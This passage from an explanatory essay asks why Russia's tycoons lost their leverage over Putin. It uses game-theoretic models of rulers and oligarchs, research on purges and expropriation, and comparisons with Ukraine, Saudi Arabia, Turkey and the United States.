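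Even the very rich have not been fully protected. Deripaska lost land and buildings in the Krasnodar region. In 2023 the fertiliser and coal magnate Andrey Melnichenko persuaded prosecutors to drop a claim to his Siberian energy company by donating to an unnamed charity. Moshkovich had met Putin several times, including on the day of the invasion, and some of his connections asked Putin to help him. Putin declined, an anonymous source told The Straits Times.

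Owners with weaker connections have to find a patron, much as Abramovich did in 1995. In 2024 Tatiana Kim, who owned 99 percent of the online retailer Wildberries, merged it with a far smaller advertising company run by associates of Kerimov. The advertising company received 35 percent of the joint business. OSW reads this stake as payment for protection from investigators, and says Putin himself approved the merger. Kim's estranged husband, who owned the other 1 percent of Wildberries, objected and turned to Ramzan Kadyrov, the ruler of Chechnya. That September the husband tried to force his way into the company's Moscow headquarters, and two guards were shot dead. The merger went ahead, and the courts took away his stake.

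Owners have resisted successfully in court only a few times. A family that owned a machine-tool plant in Ivanovo lost it to a prosecutor's suit in March 2024 and won it back on appeal, although Rostec wanted the plant. OSW suspects that other members of the elite were tired of Rostec's expansion.

The state has kept asking the remaining owners for more. NV reports that in the autumn of 2026 Russia's richest people, alarmed by the seizures, made "voluntary" contributions of hundreds of billions of roubles to the budget. Putin has signed a decree that lets the state temporarily take over refineries, communications systems and industrial sites if their owners fail to protect them from Ukrainian drones. The decree could apply to at least 167 sites.

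## Why could the oligarchs not hold Putin to his side of the bargain?

In July 2000 Putin promised to oppose reversing privatisations, but he alone decided what the promise meant. By the spring of 2001 the tycoons had lost the television channels they might have used to hold him to it. Parliament supported him, and the courts seldom ruled against the Kremlin in a case it cared about.

Economists call this a commitment problem. A ruler strong enough to keep a promise can also break it, so nobody can rely on his word. The economic historian Douglass North applied the idea to property in 1981, arguing that a government able to stop its citizens from robbing one another is also able to rob them.

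The tycoons could not credibly promise to keep their side of the bargain either, according to Tompson. They had made their fortunes with the help of officials and still needed official goodwill, so they had built lobbying networks in the Kremlin, the ministries, the Duma and the regions. A tycoon who stayed out of politics would have left decisions about his taxes and licences to officials whom his rivals were still lobbying, so Putin had reason to doubt that any of them would stay out for long.

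Tompson thinks Putin's side of the problem was worse and grew as he consolidated power. Everyone could see that nobody would be able to enforce the bargain if he later changed his mind. In December 2001, less than two years before he was taken into custody, Khodorkovsky told the *Los Angeles Times* that Russia's government machine had always been much stronger than any company or set of companies.

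### Why the rich might want a strong ruler

*Dictators and Oligarchs* (Guriev and Sonin, 2007) uses a mathematical model of two oligarchs and a ruler to explain why rich people would help a strong ruler into office despite the danger to themselves. In each period, each oligarch either produces or preys on the other, for instance by bribing a judge to hand over the other's factory. The table gives example payoffs, with oligarch A's first.

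| | B produces | B preys |
|---|---|---|
| **A produces** | 4, 4 | 0, 7 |
| **A preys** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by preying: 7 instead of 4 if B produces, and 2 instead of 0 if B preys. B is in the same position. So both prey and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if they could trust each other to produce. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A ruler can stop them from preying on each other by protecting property so well that preying is no longer profitable. If each gets p when both produce and r when both prey, and protection costs the ruler c, the total gain from protection is D = 2p - 2r - c. With p = 4, r = 2 and c = 1, D is 3.

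The ruler and the two oligarchs bargain over whether he will protect property and how much each oligarch will pay him. One of the three makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Each oligarch has a chance of a/2 of making it, and the ruler has a chance of 1 - a, so a higher a gives the oligarchs more bargaining power.

A ruler is weak if either oligarch can remove him alone. If he protects property, each oligarch gets 4, but could get 7 by removing him and preying on the other, who is still producing. To prevent that, the ruler would have to pay each of them another 3, and he has no money to do so. An oligarch who proposed protection himself would have to leave his rival 7, which is everything the two produce after paying for protection, leaving himself nothing. He prefers to let the preying continue, because he then gets 2. The weak ruler therefore protects nobody, and each oligarch gets 2.

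A ruler is strong if removing him takes both oligarchs, so he has to satisfy only one of them. He protects property, because that leaves 7 to divide instead of 4. When he makes the offer, he gives one oligarch 2, the amount that oligarch would get if the ruler fell, gives the other nothing, and keeps 5. When an oligarch makes the offer, he takes all 7 and leaves his rival and the ruler with nothing.

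The oligarchs don't know in advance which of them the ruler will rob, so they have to compare their average payoffs under a strong and a weak ruler. If a is one half, a strong ruler makes the offer half of the time, and an oligarch then gets 2 or nothing with equal chance. A quarter of the time the oligarch makes the offer himself and gets 7, and in the remaining quarter he gets nothing. His average is 0.5 plus 1.75, or 2.25, slightly better than the 2 he gets under a weak ruler. If a is only one quarter, the strong ruler makes the offer three quarters of the time, and the oligarch's average falls to 1.625, so he is better off with a weak ruler.

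If the oligarchs lose nothing by replacing a ruler, they choose a strong one when D is greater than r(1-a)/a. In the example, D is 3, so they choose a strong ruler when a is one half, which makes the threshold 2, but not when a is one quarter, which makes it 6. Total output is always higher under a strong ruler, but the oligarchs may still refuse him because no ruler can credibly promise both to protect them from each other and not to rob them himself.

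An outside threat makes the oligarchs more willing to accept a strong ruler. If a threat reduced every payoff in the table by 1.5, D would still be 3, but with a equal to one quarter, the threshold would fall from 6 to 1.5, and the oligarchs would then want a strong ruler. Yeltsin's circle was in a similar position in 1999, when they might have lost their property and freedom if Primakov and Luzhkov had won.

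### Why they cannot get rid of him

Suppose a is one quarter, but a strong ruler is already in office. Both oligarchs would prefer a weak ruler, since their payoff would be 2 rather than 1.625. In this example, they could get one without giving anything up if they acted together.

Yet neither oligarch will try to remove him. The strong ruler's average share is 3.75. If one oligarch revolts and the ruler survives, the ruler and the other oligarch can expect 5.375 between them. That second oligarch would get only 2 by joining the revolt, so the ruler can easily pay him more than that to refuse. Each oligarch knows that the other would take the bribe, so the same inability to cooperate that led them to bring the ruler in keeps him in office, although both want him gone.

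A weak ruler has no such defence, because he would have to bribe both men and can't afford it. The oligarchs can therefore replace a weak ruler with a strong one, but they can't then go back to a weak one. Guriev and Sonin compare choosing a strong ruler to making an irreversible investment. When the future is uncertain, it can be wise to keep a weak ruler and wait, even if a strong one would be better on average. They expect oligarchs to be especially cautious in countries that depend on natural resources, because resource prices swing widely.

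With more than two oligarchs, how many the ruler can safely rob depends on how many must act together to remove him. If any two can do it, he can rob only one. If it takes ten, he can rob nine, provided that the oligarchs find it too hard to organise. An earlier draft by Guriev and Sonin assumed that it would take all of them, which would let the ruler rob everyone but a single ally. Nobody knows how many it would have taken to remove Putin in 2000, and the tycoons didn't know either.

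Guriev and Sonin say much less about a "very strong" ruler, one whom the oligarchs can't remove even if they all unite. In their framework, appointing him would be equivalent to a transition to democracy, because the oligarchs would give up power with no chance of getting it back. They might still appoint him if two conditions held. First, their investments would have to need long-term protection, which a secure ruler has more reason to provide. Second, either he would have to be able to promise not to take everything, or there would have to be a real chance that he would resign, die or grow weaker. Otherwise he could come to power only against the oligarchs' will, through a popular uprising or a split among them.

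The comparison with democracy works only if voters can remove a ruler when the oligarchs cannot, and Russian voters gradually lost that ability. Putin came close to being a very strong ruler with no competitive elections to restrain him.

### How closely does the model match Russia?

Guriev and Sonin use Russia as their main illustration. In their account, the oligarchs at first gained from preying on the state and on outside shareholders. Once they had consolidated their companies and commodity prices had risen, they wanted their property to be secure. Most of them therefore backed Putin's law-and-order campaign, but he then became too strong for them to control.

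The record of 1999 supports only part of this. The oligarchs did not choose Putin as a group, and those who helped him mostly thought they were getting a weak ruler. The record better fits a possibility mentioned in the earlier draft, that a weak ruler may win popular support and become a strong one. In that case, the oligarchs misjudge how long their ruler will stay weak, rather than accepting the risk of a strong one.

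The model better explains what happened next. Putin repeatedly took from one tycoon while another helped or gained. Abramovich bought Berezovsky's shares in ORT. A fund linked to LUKoil went to court to close TV-6, and Sibneft's owners abandoned Yukos after Khodorkovsky's arrest. The bankers of 1996 who kept their businesses had good reason to stay quiet.

Putin also made it hard to tell who was to blame. He said nothing for months while prosecutors pursued Yukos's owners in 2003, and the company's defenders blamed the case on officials they said were out of control and hoped he would step in. Tompson compares the tycoons with Russian peasants who appealed to a just tsar against his wicked nobles. It is unclear how many of Yukos's defenders believed that officials were acting on their own, but open defiance was bound to fail, so they had every reason to act as if they did.

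There is weaker evidence that Putin protected the tycoons from one another, as a strong ruler in the model would. Braguinsky found similar rates of loss under Yeltsin and Putin, but he counted losses to the state and to private rivals together, so his figures can't show whether Putin provided this protection. Private fights did continue. Potanin and Deripaska fought over Norilsk Nickel from 2008 to 2012, with help from their allies in government and lawsuits abroad, according to Markus (2017), in *The Atlas That has Not Shrugged*. Markus adds that most Russians who dropped off the billionaire lists between 2006 and 2015 were victims of the market or of unscrupulous rivals, not of the state.

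### Could the tycoons have united against him?

Markus thinks the tycoons' main weakness was that they could not cooperate. But cooperation helps only if the allies together are stronger than the ruler and can trust one another after they win. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study both conditions in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). In their model, any alliance with more than half of the players' total power can eliminate everyone else, and its members may then turn on each other.

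In a game with four players whose powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker players hold 12 of the total 22, a majority, so they can eliminate the strongest. They must also consider what would happen next. The players with 3 and 4 could eliminate the player with 5, but then 4 would eliminate 3, so 3 would refuse. The weaker partner in any other pair would refuse for the same reason, and no player could act alone because none has more than half of the 12. The three are therefore safe from one another and can unite against the strongest.

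If the strongest player has 13 instead of 10, the other three together have only 12 of the total 25, so they lose even if they trust each other completely. An alliance can also fail because one member is too strong. Players with 3, 4 and 8 could beat the player with 10, but the player with 8 could then eliminate the other two, so they would be unwise to join him.

Markus's explanation treats Putin as the player with 10. That may have been true in early 2000, when Gusinsky and Berezovsky still had their television channels, the governors were still independent and Yeltsin's former aides still ran the Kremlin staff. But Berezovsky and Gusinsky had spent the previous year on opposite sides. After 2003 Putin looks more like the player with 13. The business associations responded jointly on the day of Khodorkovsky's arrest, and Putin refused to discuss the case. Some owners may also have worried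 about how powerful Khodorkovsky would become if he won, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Nobody can measure political power in whole numbers, and people in politics often misjudge who is stronger. Prigozhin had more armed men than any tycoon before him, but his march ended within a day.

### When supporters can believe a ruler

Rulers keep some of their promises, or nobody would fight for them. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) examines what makes such promises believable. The ruler in his model collects the country's revenue but must fight off occasional challengers. To win, he needs supporters, whom Myerson calls captains. They will fight only if they expect him to pay them afterwards, but once he has won, he is tempted to keep the money.

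In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler collects 90 a year, and a challenger with 30 captains appears every five years on average. The ruler needs 30 captains of his own to have an even chance of winning. Each must receive 2.5 a year to make fighting worthwhile, so the ruler pays out 75 and keeps 15. Allowing for the risk of defeat and the lower value of future income, keeping his word is worth 100 to him. If he stopped paying the captains, he could keep all 90 a year until the next challenger beat him, which is worth 360. The captains can work this out, so they won't fight for him.

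The leader can recruit supporters only if they are able to remove him as soon as he cheats. Cheating is then worth nothing to him, while keeping his word is still worth 100. Myerson concludes that an ambitious leader gains from giving his supporters a court, a place where they meet regularly, hear each other's complaints and can remove him if he mistreats any one of them. It isn't enough for the cheated man to leave. In the example, a leader whose supporters never share complaints can't credibly recruit anyone against rivals with more than about 12 captains. If supporters share complaints but can only abandon him at the next challenge, the limit is about 16. If they can remove him at once, it is about 38.

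The Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs gave the tycoons a place to share complaints and meet Putin regularly. But they could not remove him, and after 2000 no serious challenger appeared whom they could threaten to support. Markus notes that the Kremlin ignored the union's appeals on behalf of Khodorkovsky and Yevtushenkov.

Myerson also argues that a leader who can always recruit new supporters has no reason to reward the old ones. Tompson writes that Putin at first had few people he trusted enough for senior posts, and kept many of Yeltsin's officials for most of his first term. As he promoted colleagues from St Petersburg and the security services, he needed the older group less. Myerson adds that a court protects only people its members regard as their own, so a ruler can cheat outsiders without alarming anyone else. Putin's friends and former colleagues could watch him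 ruin Berezovsky and Khodorkovsky without concluding that he would do the same to them.

By this logic, nobody who foresaw the outcome would help a future tyrant into power, so Myerson treats tyrannies as exceptional cases in which the early supporters misjudged their leader. That describes Berezovsky well, but not Abramovich, who supported Putin in 1999 and later got a good price for Sibneft. Putin also kept his promise to give Yeltsin immunity, though he gave up very little by doing so.

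A ruling party can also protect its members' property from the leader, as a court might. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, describes a model by Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer in which party members learn whenever the leader takes another member's property. This gives them a reason to defend one another, while the leader can rob outsiders one at a time without anyone else knowing. Putin's party gave its members little such protection. Strukov, the gold producer, belonged to it and still lost his company.

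Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2013), in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership*, suggest another way to make property safer. Rulers who both own a lot of property and expect to lose power have a selfish reason to maintain honest courts, because they will need those courts themselves. If rulers cared only about their average income, the model's setup would imply that a ruling group fully protects property only when its share of the country's assets and its chance of losing power add up to more than 100 percent. A group that owned 30 percent of the assets would do so only if its chance of losing power were above 70 percent. Cautious rulers would offer some protection even if that chance were lower.

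Polishchuk and Syunyaev also find support for the theory in data from many countries. The theory contradicts the economist Mancur Olson's older idea that a ruler who expects to stay in power for a long time will protect property so that he can tax a growing economy. They cite research showing that property tends to be less secure under regimes that have lasted longer. Putin's friends own a great deal, but he has held power since 1999 and gives them little reason to prepare for life under someone else.

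### Rival explanations

The commitment problem explains why the tycoons couldn't rely on Putin's promise, but not how he became strong enough to break it when Yeltsin had not been. There are at least six other explanations for their defeat.

Putin could not have subdued the oligarchs without control of the police, prosecutors and security services, which he used against Gusinsky, Berezovsky and Khodorkovsky. Yeltsin had the same agencies, prisons and vague laws, but he didn't firmly control the agencies. In 1999 his own prosecutor general was investigating Yeltsin's family. Putin had run the FSB, and his old colleague Patrushev ran it after him. So the relevant change was in who commanded these agencies, not in how much force the state had.

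Popular support best explains why Putin could use that force so soon. Guriev and Sonin measure a ruler's strength by the support he has independently of the oligarchs. Yeltsin was deeply unpopular at the start of 1996, whereas Putin had overwhelming approval by the autumn of 1999. He had not yet taken over any hostile channel, and NTV was still reducing his party's vote, so his approval can't have come from control of television. Later ratings are weaker evidence of independent support, because by then the state controlled what most Russians watched.

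Oil money strengthened Putin, but the tycoons did not regain their influence when it ran short. As prices rose, the government stopped depending on bankers for loans. Egorov and Sonin cite a study by Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei that found windfalls make moderately entrenched autocracies significantly more autocratic. But if revenue were the main source of Putin's power over the tycoons, they should have recovered some leverage when prices collapsed in 2008 and again in 2014. In 2008 Deripaska needed a loan from the state. In 2014 the 21 richest Russians lost $61 billion, a quarter of their wealth, and according to Markus they sought compensation from the budget instead of pressing Putin to change his policy in Ukraine. The Duma passed a bill to compensate people whose assets abroad had been seized, but the government rejected it.

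Most Russians regarded the privatisations as theft, which made the tycoons easier to attack. Markus thinks public resentment of the rich also made honest elections risky for them, so they had little reason to help Putin's opponents. But the privatisations were just as unpopular under Yeltsin, when the tycoons were at their most influential. A bad title made it easier for Putin to seize a business, but owners with cleaner titles were not safe either. Gusinsky had built NTV himself, Tinkov had founded his own bank, and Yevtushenkov had bought Bashneft between 2005 and 2009 in close coordination with the Kremlin.

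In theory, keeping money abroad let each tycoon threaten to withdraw investment and jobs without needing the others to join in. But a tycoon who could move to London also had less reason to fight for honest courts at home. Markus finds that this second effect was stronger, because Putin paid little attention to the threat. An unnamed oligarch told an interviewer that the Kremlin knew the attack on Bashneft would frighten investors and went ahead to deliver the message "Behave yourself". Logvinenko (2018) points out that the government had also removed most restrictions on moving capital across the border in 2006, soon after breaking up Yukos's oil business, which suggests that Putin did not fear capital flight.

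Some owners even came back. Mikhail Gutseriyev left Russia in 2007 under pressure to sell his oil company, Russneft, and returned in 2010.

The last explanation is that the tycoons never had much influence to lose, despite what they claimed. Treisman's figures for the seven bankers' share of the economy and his list of their defeats under Yeltsin support this. Tompson also thinks the tycoons' help in 1996 has been exaggerated, since diverted state funds far exceeded the money they gave.

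But this can't be the whole answer, for two reasons. Putin moved first against the owners of NTV and ORT, which he would hardly have needed to do if they had been harmless. And the largest owners became richer while they were losing influence, so they didn't lose it for lack of wealth. Ownership became more concentrated during Putin's first years in office. Tompson cites an estimate that eight groups of shareholders controlled 85 percent of the value of Russia's 64 largest private companies by the end of 2001. Another study he cites found that the ten largest business groups produced 38.7 percent of industrial output in 2002.

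Putin's popularity and his control of the security agencies therefore explain most of the tycoons' loss of leverage between 1996 and 2003. Oil revenue, questionable property titles and foreign bank accounts made it easier for him to subdue the tycoons, but none of these factors distinguishes the years when they had leverage from the years when they did not.

### What the models leave out

Egorov and Sonin warn against mistaking such models for descriptions of real dictatorships. They write that a game between a dictator and one subordinate resembles a regime about as closely as a game between a boss and an employee resembles a company.

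Guriev and Sonin's model, in which the ruler decides whom to rob and collects the money himself, leaves out the officials between the ruler and the tycoons. For Russia this is its most important omission, because many seizures there began with someone lower down who wanted the company. Sechin, who ran Rosneft, reportedly organised the attack on Bashneft. Markus describes officials at every level competing for whatever they can extract from business, which would make it hard for Putin to keep his word even if he wanted to. A tycoon had to fear that the president would change his mind, and also that he would be unable or unwilling to restrain his subordinates.

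The models also offer little explanation of how a ruler picks his victims. Guriev and Sonin assume that he chooses at random, which is why each oligarch in the example has an even chance of losing everything. Putin's early choices were more predictable. He began with critics who owned television channels, then targeted a critic who financed political parties. The other oligarchs could reasonably believe that obedience would keep them safe, so they had less reason to unite than the model's oligarchs do. The later seizures from loyal owners look closer to random, but by then the tycoons no longer had the means to resist.

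Finally, in Guriev and Sonin's model, an oligarch who loses everything returns in the next period and bargains again. Putin's victims did not return, and their companies went to Rosneft, Gazprom and other owners who depended on him, so each seizure left fewer people who could have joined forces against the next one.

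## Do wealthy backers in other countries lose their hold on rulers too?

Putin was popular and controlled the police and prosecutors, which explains most of what happened to Russia's tycoons. Rulers elsewhere have had both advantages, one or neither, and rich business owners have fared very differently under them. Ukraine's biggest business owners outlasted four presidents, while Saudi Arabia's crown prince subdued his country's richest men within three months. In the United States, Elon Musk quarrelled publicly with President Donald Trump in June 2025 and kept all his companies.

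### Do autocrats gain by robbing the rich?

Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *If You're Against Them You're With Us*, compared Latin American autocrats between 1950 and 2002, using data on seizures of land, natural resources and banks. Those who seized a lot of property from the rich tended to stay in power longer.

In their explanation, a "launching organisation", such as a party or a faction of the army, puts the ruler in office. Its members can't tell whether the new ruler will stay loyal to them or drop them and make a deal with the established rich. If he robs the established rich, he can hardly make that deal, so the organisation has more reason to trust him.

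The article's appendix, *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation*, models this as a game. In an example with invented numbers that fit the model's conditions, the established rich own 1 in total. A ruler who seizes it keeps 0.6 and gives the launching organisation 0.4. A disloyal ruler who leaves the rich in place can still extract 0.6 from them, but gives the launching organisation nothing. A coup costs the organisation 0.2 and succeeds half the time.

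If a disloyal ruler spares the rich, the organisation attempts a coup, because a coup is worth 0.5 minus 0.2, or 0.3, to it and it otherwise gets nothing. The ruler's expected payoff then falls by half, from 0.6 to 0.3. He could prevent the coup by robbing the rich, but he relies on their support, so robbing them would lower his payoff by 0.4, to 0.2. He therefore spares them and risks the coup. A loyal ruler relies on the rich much less. Robbing them lowers his payoff by only 0.1, to 0.5, so he does it. The organisation sees the seizure, concludes that he is loyal and accepts its 0.4 instead of attempting a coup.

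This is fairly good for backers, since the ruler takes other people's property to keep the backers' trust. But a rich backer can rely on this only if the ruler counts him as part of the launching organisation. Berezovsky had helped Putin to power, but Putin still treated him like one of the established rich. By 2003 Putin relied more on the siloviki, some of whom gained from the break-up of Yukos.

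The Latin American evidence has two weaknesses as a guide to what happens to tycoons. A ruler who already feels safe can risk seizing more, so security may lead to seizures as well as result from them. And many of the victims were landowners and foreign companies that had done nothing to bring the ruler to power.

### How often do rulers turn on the people who helped them?

Research on purges is less reassuring for backers. *To Purge or Not to Purge?* (Goldring and Matthews 2021) followed 572 members of the top ruling bodies of 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020, from the Soviet Politburo to Chile's junta. It counted members as purged when the ruler expelled them from that body and from every other leading post.

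Rulers purged 46 of the 145 founding members (32 percent) and 45 of the 427 who joined later (11 percent). The gap remained after Goldring and Matthews allowed for age, length of service, military background and type of regime. They argue that founders are more dangerous because they bargained for their posts when the ruler still needed them, hired their own subordinates and learned during the seizure of power which colleagues they could trust. Rulers executed only two of the purged founders, compared with 20 of the 45 purged latecomers. Half of the purged founders went to prison and nine went into exile. Goldring and Matthews think rulers avoid killing founders because it would make martyrs of them and frighten the others into acting first.

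These people were officials and officers with posts to lose, and few tycoons sit on a ruling council. The closest thing to a wealthy backer in this research is a civilian who helps plan a coup. In *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (2023), Goldring and Matthews studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies that took power through coups between 1948 and 2000. Soldiers and security men who had been key plotters could overthrow another ruler, and rulers purged 17 percent of them, compared with only 4 percent of other soldiers and security men.

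Rulers purged only one of the nine civilian plotters. Goldring and Matthews had expected civilians to be in the most danger, because they had shown the same willingness to plot as military plotters but commanded no troops. Five of the nine were Czechoslovak Communists whose own party took power in 1948, so they were hardly outsiders who had helped someone else. Nine people are too few to show whether being unarmed makes a backer safer, because he is less of a threat, or less safe, because he can't fight back.

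*Autocrats and their business allies* (Sinanoglu 2025) examines business owners directly, in 76 countries from 1992 to 2019. All had experienced authoritarian rule but had held at least one competitive election, and the sample excluded oil-rich states. Experts rated the business elite as opponents of the government in only about 15 percent of country-years. Business was less likely to oppose governments that traded more favours for bribes. An increase of one standard deviation in this trading was associated with 55 to 70 percent lower odds of opposition. The result held in most statistical models, though not in the simplest ones.

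Sinanoglu argues that favours weaken the owners who accept them. An owner who lives on state contracts would lose them by rebelling. He has also broken the law to get them, so the ruler can prosecute him and win applause for fighting corruption, and the opposition doesn't want to be seen with him. Lajos Simicska, a Hungarian construction and media owner, helped Prime Minister Viktor Orbán win elections. After they fell out, Simicska's outlets published damaging stories about government corruption. Orbán's party still won easily in 2018, and the opposition parties denied taking Simicska's money. Simicska lost his media companies, the government barred his construction firm from public contracts, and a childhood friend of Orbán's took over his role.

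Markus blamed the Russian tycoons' weakness on their rivalry, and some evidence suggests that owners with common interests are safer. In *Elites, Financial Networks, and Commitment in Dictatorships*, Derpanopoulos (2018) used the Panama Papers, a leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies, to see which rich people in 51 dictatorships owned companies together. He compared these ties with the price of insurance against expropriation from 2002 to 2013. The insurance was cheaper where owners had more ties. A rise of one standard deviation in the density of ties went with a fall of up to half a standard deviation in the risk of expropriation.

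Derpanopoulos thinks that owners who invest together warn one another when a ruler is cheating them. If the ruler pays them less, an isolated owner can't tell whether the economy is bad or the ruler is keeping the money. In one of his examples with seven owners, a piece of news reaches an average of 1.3 owners when most have no ties, and 4.4 when they are closely linked. But the cause could also run the other way, since owners who feel safe may be more willing to invest together. Insurers also set prices based on what they expect to happen, which may differ from what rulers do.

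A bargain with a ruler may also end when the ruler leaves office. *Personalist Property* (2023), a working paper, found that foreign investors faced no greater risk of expropriation under rulers with few constraints, but that the risk rose when such a ruler left office because of terminal illness or an accident.

None of this evidence shows how often wealthy backers lose their influence. Berezovsky and Khodorkovsky are well known because they fell so far, while Potanin, who kept his fortune by paying when Putin expected him to, has had far fewer books written about him. A count of arrests and seizures drawn from famous cases therefore exaggerates how often backers are ruined. Even among the founders in the purge data, two thirds escaped. But any count of arrests and seizures also misses owners who lost their influence while keeping their companies and money, and nobody records those losses.

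### Three countries with different outcomes

The table compares Russia with four other countries, chosen to include different outcomes, so it doesn't show how common each outcome is.

| Country and period | Who controlled force? | Could owners unite? | Could elections remove the ruler? | What happened to the biggest owners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia after 2003 | Putin | Not against him | Not in practice | They kept their companies if he allowed it |
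| Ukraine, 2004 to 2021 | The president, but weakly | Seldom, as they backed rival politicians | Yes | Most kept their companies and channels |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | The king and crown prince | No | No | Many gave up assets to leave detention |
| Turkey since 2016 | President Erdoğan | They had an association, but prosecutors pursued its leaders | Yes, with growing difficulty | Loyal owners rose and some others lost everything |
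| United States, 2025 and 2026 | The president, subject to the courts | Yes, but they competed for contracts and favours | Yes | They kept their companies |

**Ukraine.** Ukraine privatised its industry in much the same way as Russia, and its tycoons bought television channels too. In 2004, President Leonid Kuchma's son-in-law, Viktor Pinchuk, and the coal and steel owner Rinat Akhmetov bought the country's largest steelworks for about $800 million. After mass protests brought the opposition to power that winter, the new government cancelled the sale and resold the steelworks to a foreign company for $4.8 billion. Pinchuk and Akhmetov lost the plant but remained among the richest men in Ukraine and kept their television channels.

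Rivalry among the oligarchs helped Putin in Russia, but it did Ukraine's tycoons less harm. They backed different politicians, any of whom might win. Voters or protesters removed the president or his chosen successor in 2004, 2010, 2014 and 2019, so no president had long enough to take over all the channels and prosecutors' offices. A tycoon who lost favour could wait for the next election and help to finance it. Petro Poroshenko, who had made his money in chocolate and owned a news channel, became president himself in 2014. Billionaires enter politics fairly often. *Billionaire Politicians* (2023) found that over 11 percent of the more than 2,000 billionaires it covered worldwide had held or sought political office.

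Changes of government still hurt some owners. Betz and Pond (2022), in *Politically Connected Owners*, link political turnover to changes in company ownership, as people with friends in the new government acquire firms and people who no longer have friends in government give theirs up. They expect this to happen more where property rights are weak.

Ihor Kolomoisky's career is the closest Ukrainian parallel to Berezovsky's. In 2014 he became governor of his home region and paid for volunteer battalions to fight Russian-backed separatists. President Poroshenko dismissed him a year later, after armed men linked to him appeared at a state oil company, and in 2016 the state took over his bank, PrivatBank, which had a shortfall of more than $5 billion. Kolomoisky's television channel had made the comedian Volodymyr Zelensky a star, and it supported him against Poroshenko in 2019. In 2020 Zelensky,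 by then president, signed a law that made it impossible to return the bank to Kolomoisky, although many people had expected him to give it back.

Unlike Putin, Zelensky was under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, which insisted on the law as a condition of a loan that Ukraine needed. The fund's billions of dollars were more useful to him than the friendly coverage Kolomoisky could offer. A backer can evidently lose his hold on a ruler who is weak and short of money, if somebody else is more useful.

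Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 ended the tycoons' remaining influence. Zelensky's popularity soared, martial law suspended elections, and the main channels began broadcasting a joint news programme. Akhmetov lost his steelworks in Mariupol to the Russian army. That July he gave up his television licences, citing a new law that would have restricted anyone officially listed as an oligarch. In November the government used wartime powers to take over several large companies, including an oil producer partly owned by Kolomoisky. Police arrested him in September 2023 for fraud and money laundering. The case against him looks stronger than most of the Russian cases, since an English court found in 2025 that he and his partner had defrauded PrivatBank. But as in Russia, the owners became weak once the president was both popular and in command of force.

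**Saudi Arabia.** Mohammed bin Salman became defence minister in 2015, when his father Salman became king. In June 2017 the king made him crown prince in place of his cousin Muhammed bin Nayef. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* notes that the king also dismissed bin Nayef from all his official posts. On 4 November the king put his son in charge of a new anti-corruption committee. That night officers began detaining princes, ministers and businessmen, and held most of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. The king also dismissed the head of the National Guard, the last large armed force under another branch of the family.

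The detainees had no parliament, independent court or election to turn to, and they could hardly organise from a guarded hotel. By the end of January 2018 most had left after agreeing to hand over assets. The government later said it had summoned 381 people, settled with 87 and recovered more than 400 billion riyals, about $107 billion. It did not publish the settlements, so outsiders cannot check the total. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, the country's best-known investor, went back to running his company. Waleed al-Ibrahim, who controlled the region's largest private broadcaster, remained its chairman, but the state ended up with most of the shares.

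Few of these men had helped the crown prince to power. Most had grown rich under earlier kings, so they resemble the established rich in Albertus and Menaldo's theory more than Berezovsky. Their case shows how quickly a ruler who controls every armed force can subdue rich men, even those with money and friends abroad.

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has led Turkey since 2003, and for his first several years the army and the courts were hostile to him. Businessmen who followed the preacher Fethullah Gülen supported his party against them. So did Gülen's followers in the police and the prosecution service, who put hundreds of military officers on trial. By 2013 the army no longer threatened Erdoğan, and he and the Gülenists fell out. He blamed them for the failed coup of July 2016. The state then took over about a thousand companies, and many of the owners, who had backed Erdoğan, lost everything.

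Other owners fell for different reasons. Aydın Doğan's newspapers and channels had criticised the government, and in 2009 the tax authorities fined his group about $2.5 billion. He sold some of his papers over the next few years and in 2018 sold the rest of his main outlets to a family friendly to Erdoğan, which paid with a loan from a state bank. Meanwhile, construction companies close to Erdoğan won contracts for airports, roads and power stations, and several of them bought media companies. According to Sinanoglu, a seat on the president's plane for official visits abroad became a sign of favour.

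Turkish governments before Erdoğan's also used tax exemptions for political ends, but decisions about them became more centralised and nepotistic after 2018, when Turkey gave its president much greater powers. These findings come from Elise Massicard and Ayça Alemdaroğlu's study of more than 300 charitable foundations that received exemptions between 1967 and 2022, as summarised by CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University.

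Some of the old industrial families have kept their companies without becoming Erdoğan's friends. Their business association, TÜSİAD, occasionally criticises him. After two of its leaders did so in February 2025, police took them in for questioning and a judge barred them from leaving the country. Erdoğan still has to win elections, and in 2023 he won the runoff with only 52 percent. The opposition has governed Istanbul since 2019, but in March 2025 police arrested the city's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, who was expected to run for president. Turkish owners therefore have some hope of a change of government, though helping to bring it about has become more dangerous.

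### Could American technology billionaires end up like Russia's oligarchs?

At Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google sat in front of many of his cabinet nominees. *The Disposable Oligarchs* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, argues that such alliances are dangerous for the billionaires as well as for democracy. A leader gathering power wants to control whatever could still check him, and independent wealth is the most important check. He therefore welcomes rich allies while he is weak, but has a reason to go after them as he gets stronger. The essay also argues that rich people tend to assume their money and connections will protect them, as the Russian tycoons did.

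In *Oligarchs are more visible than ever. That also makes them more vulnerable*, the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller (2025) argues that the danger to billionaires who openly take part in government comes from the public, who will blame them for the government's scandals and broken promises. He thinks unions, civic groups and opposition parties can use this against them.

There are four main reasons to expect American billionaires to do better than the Russians did.

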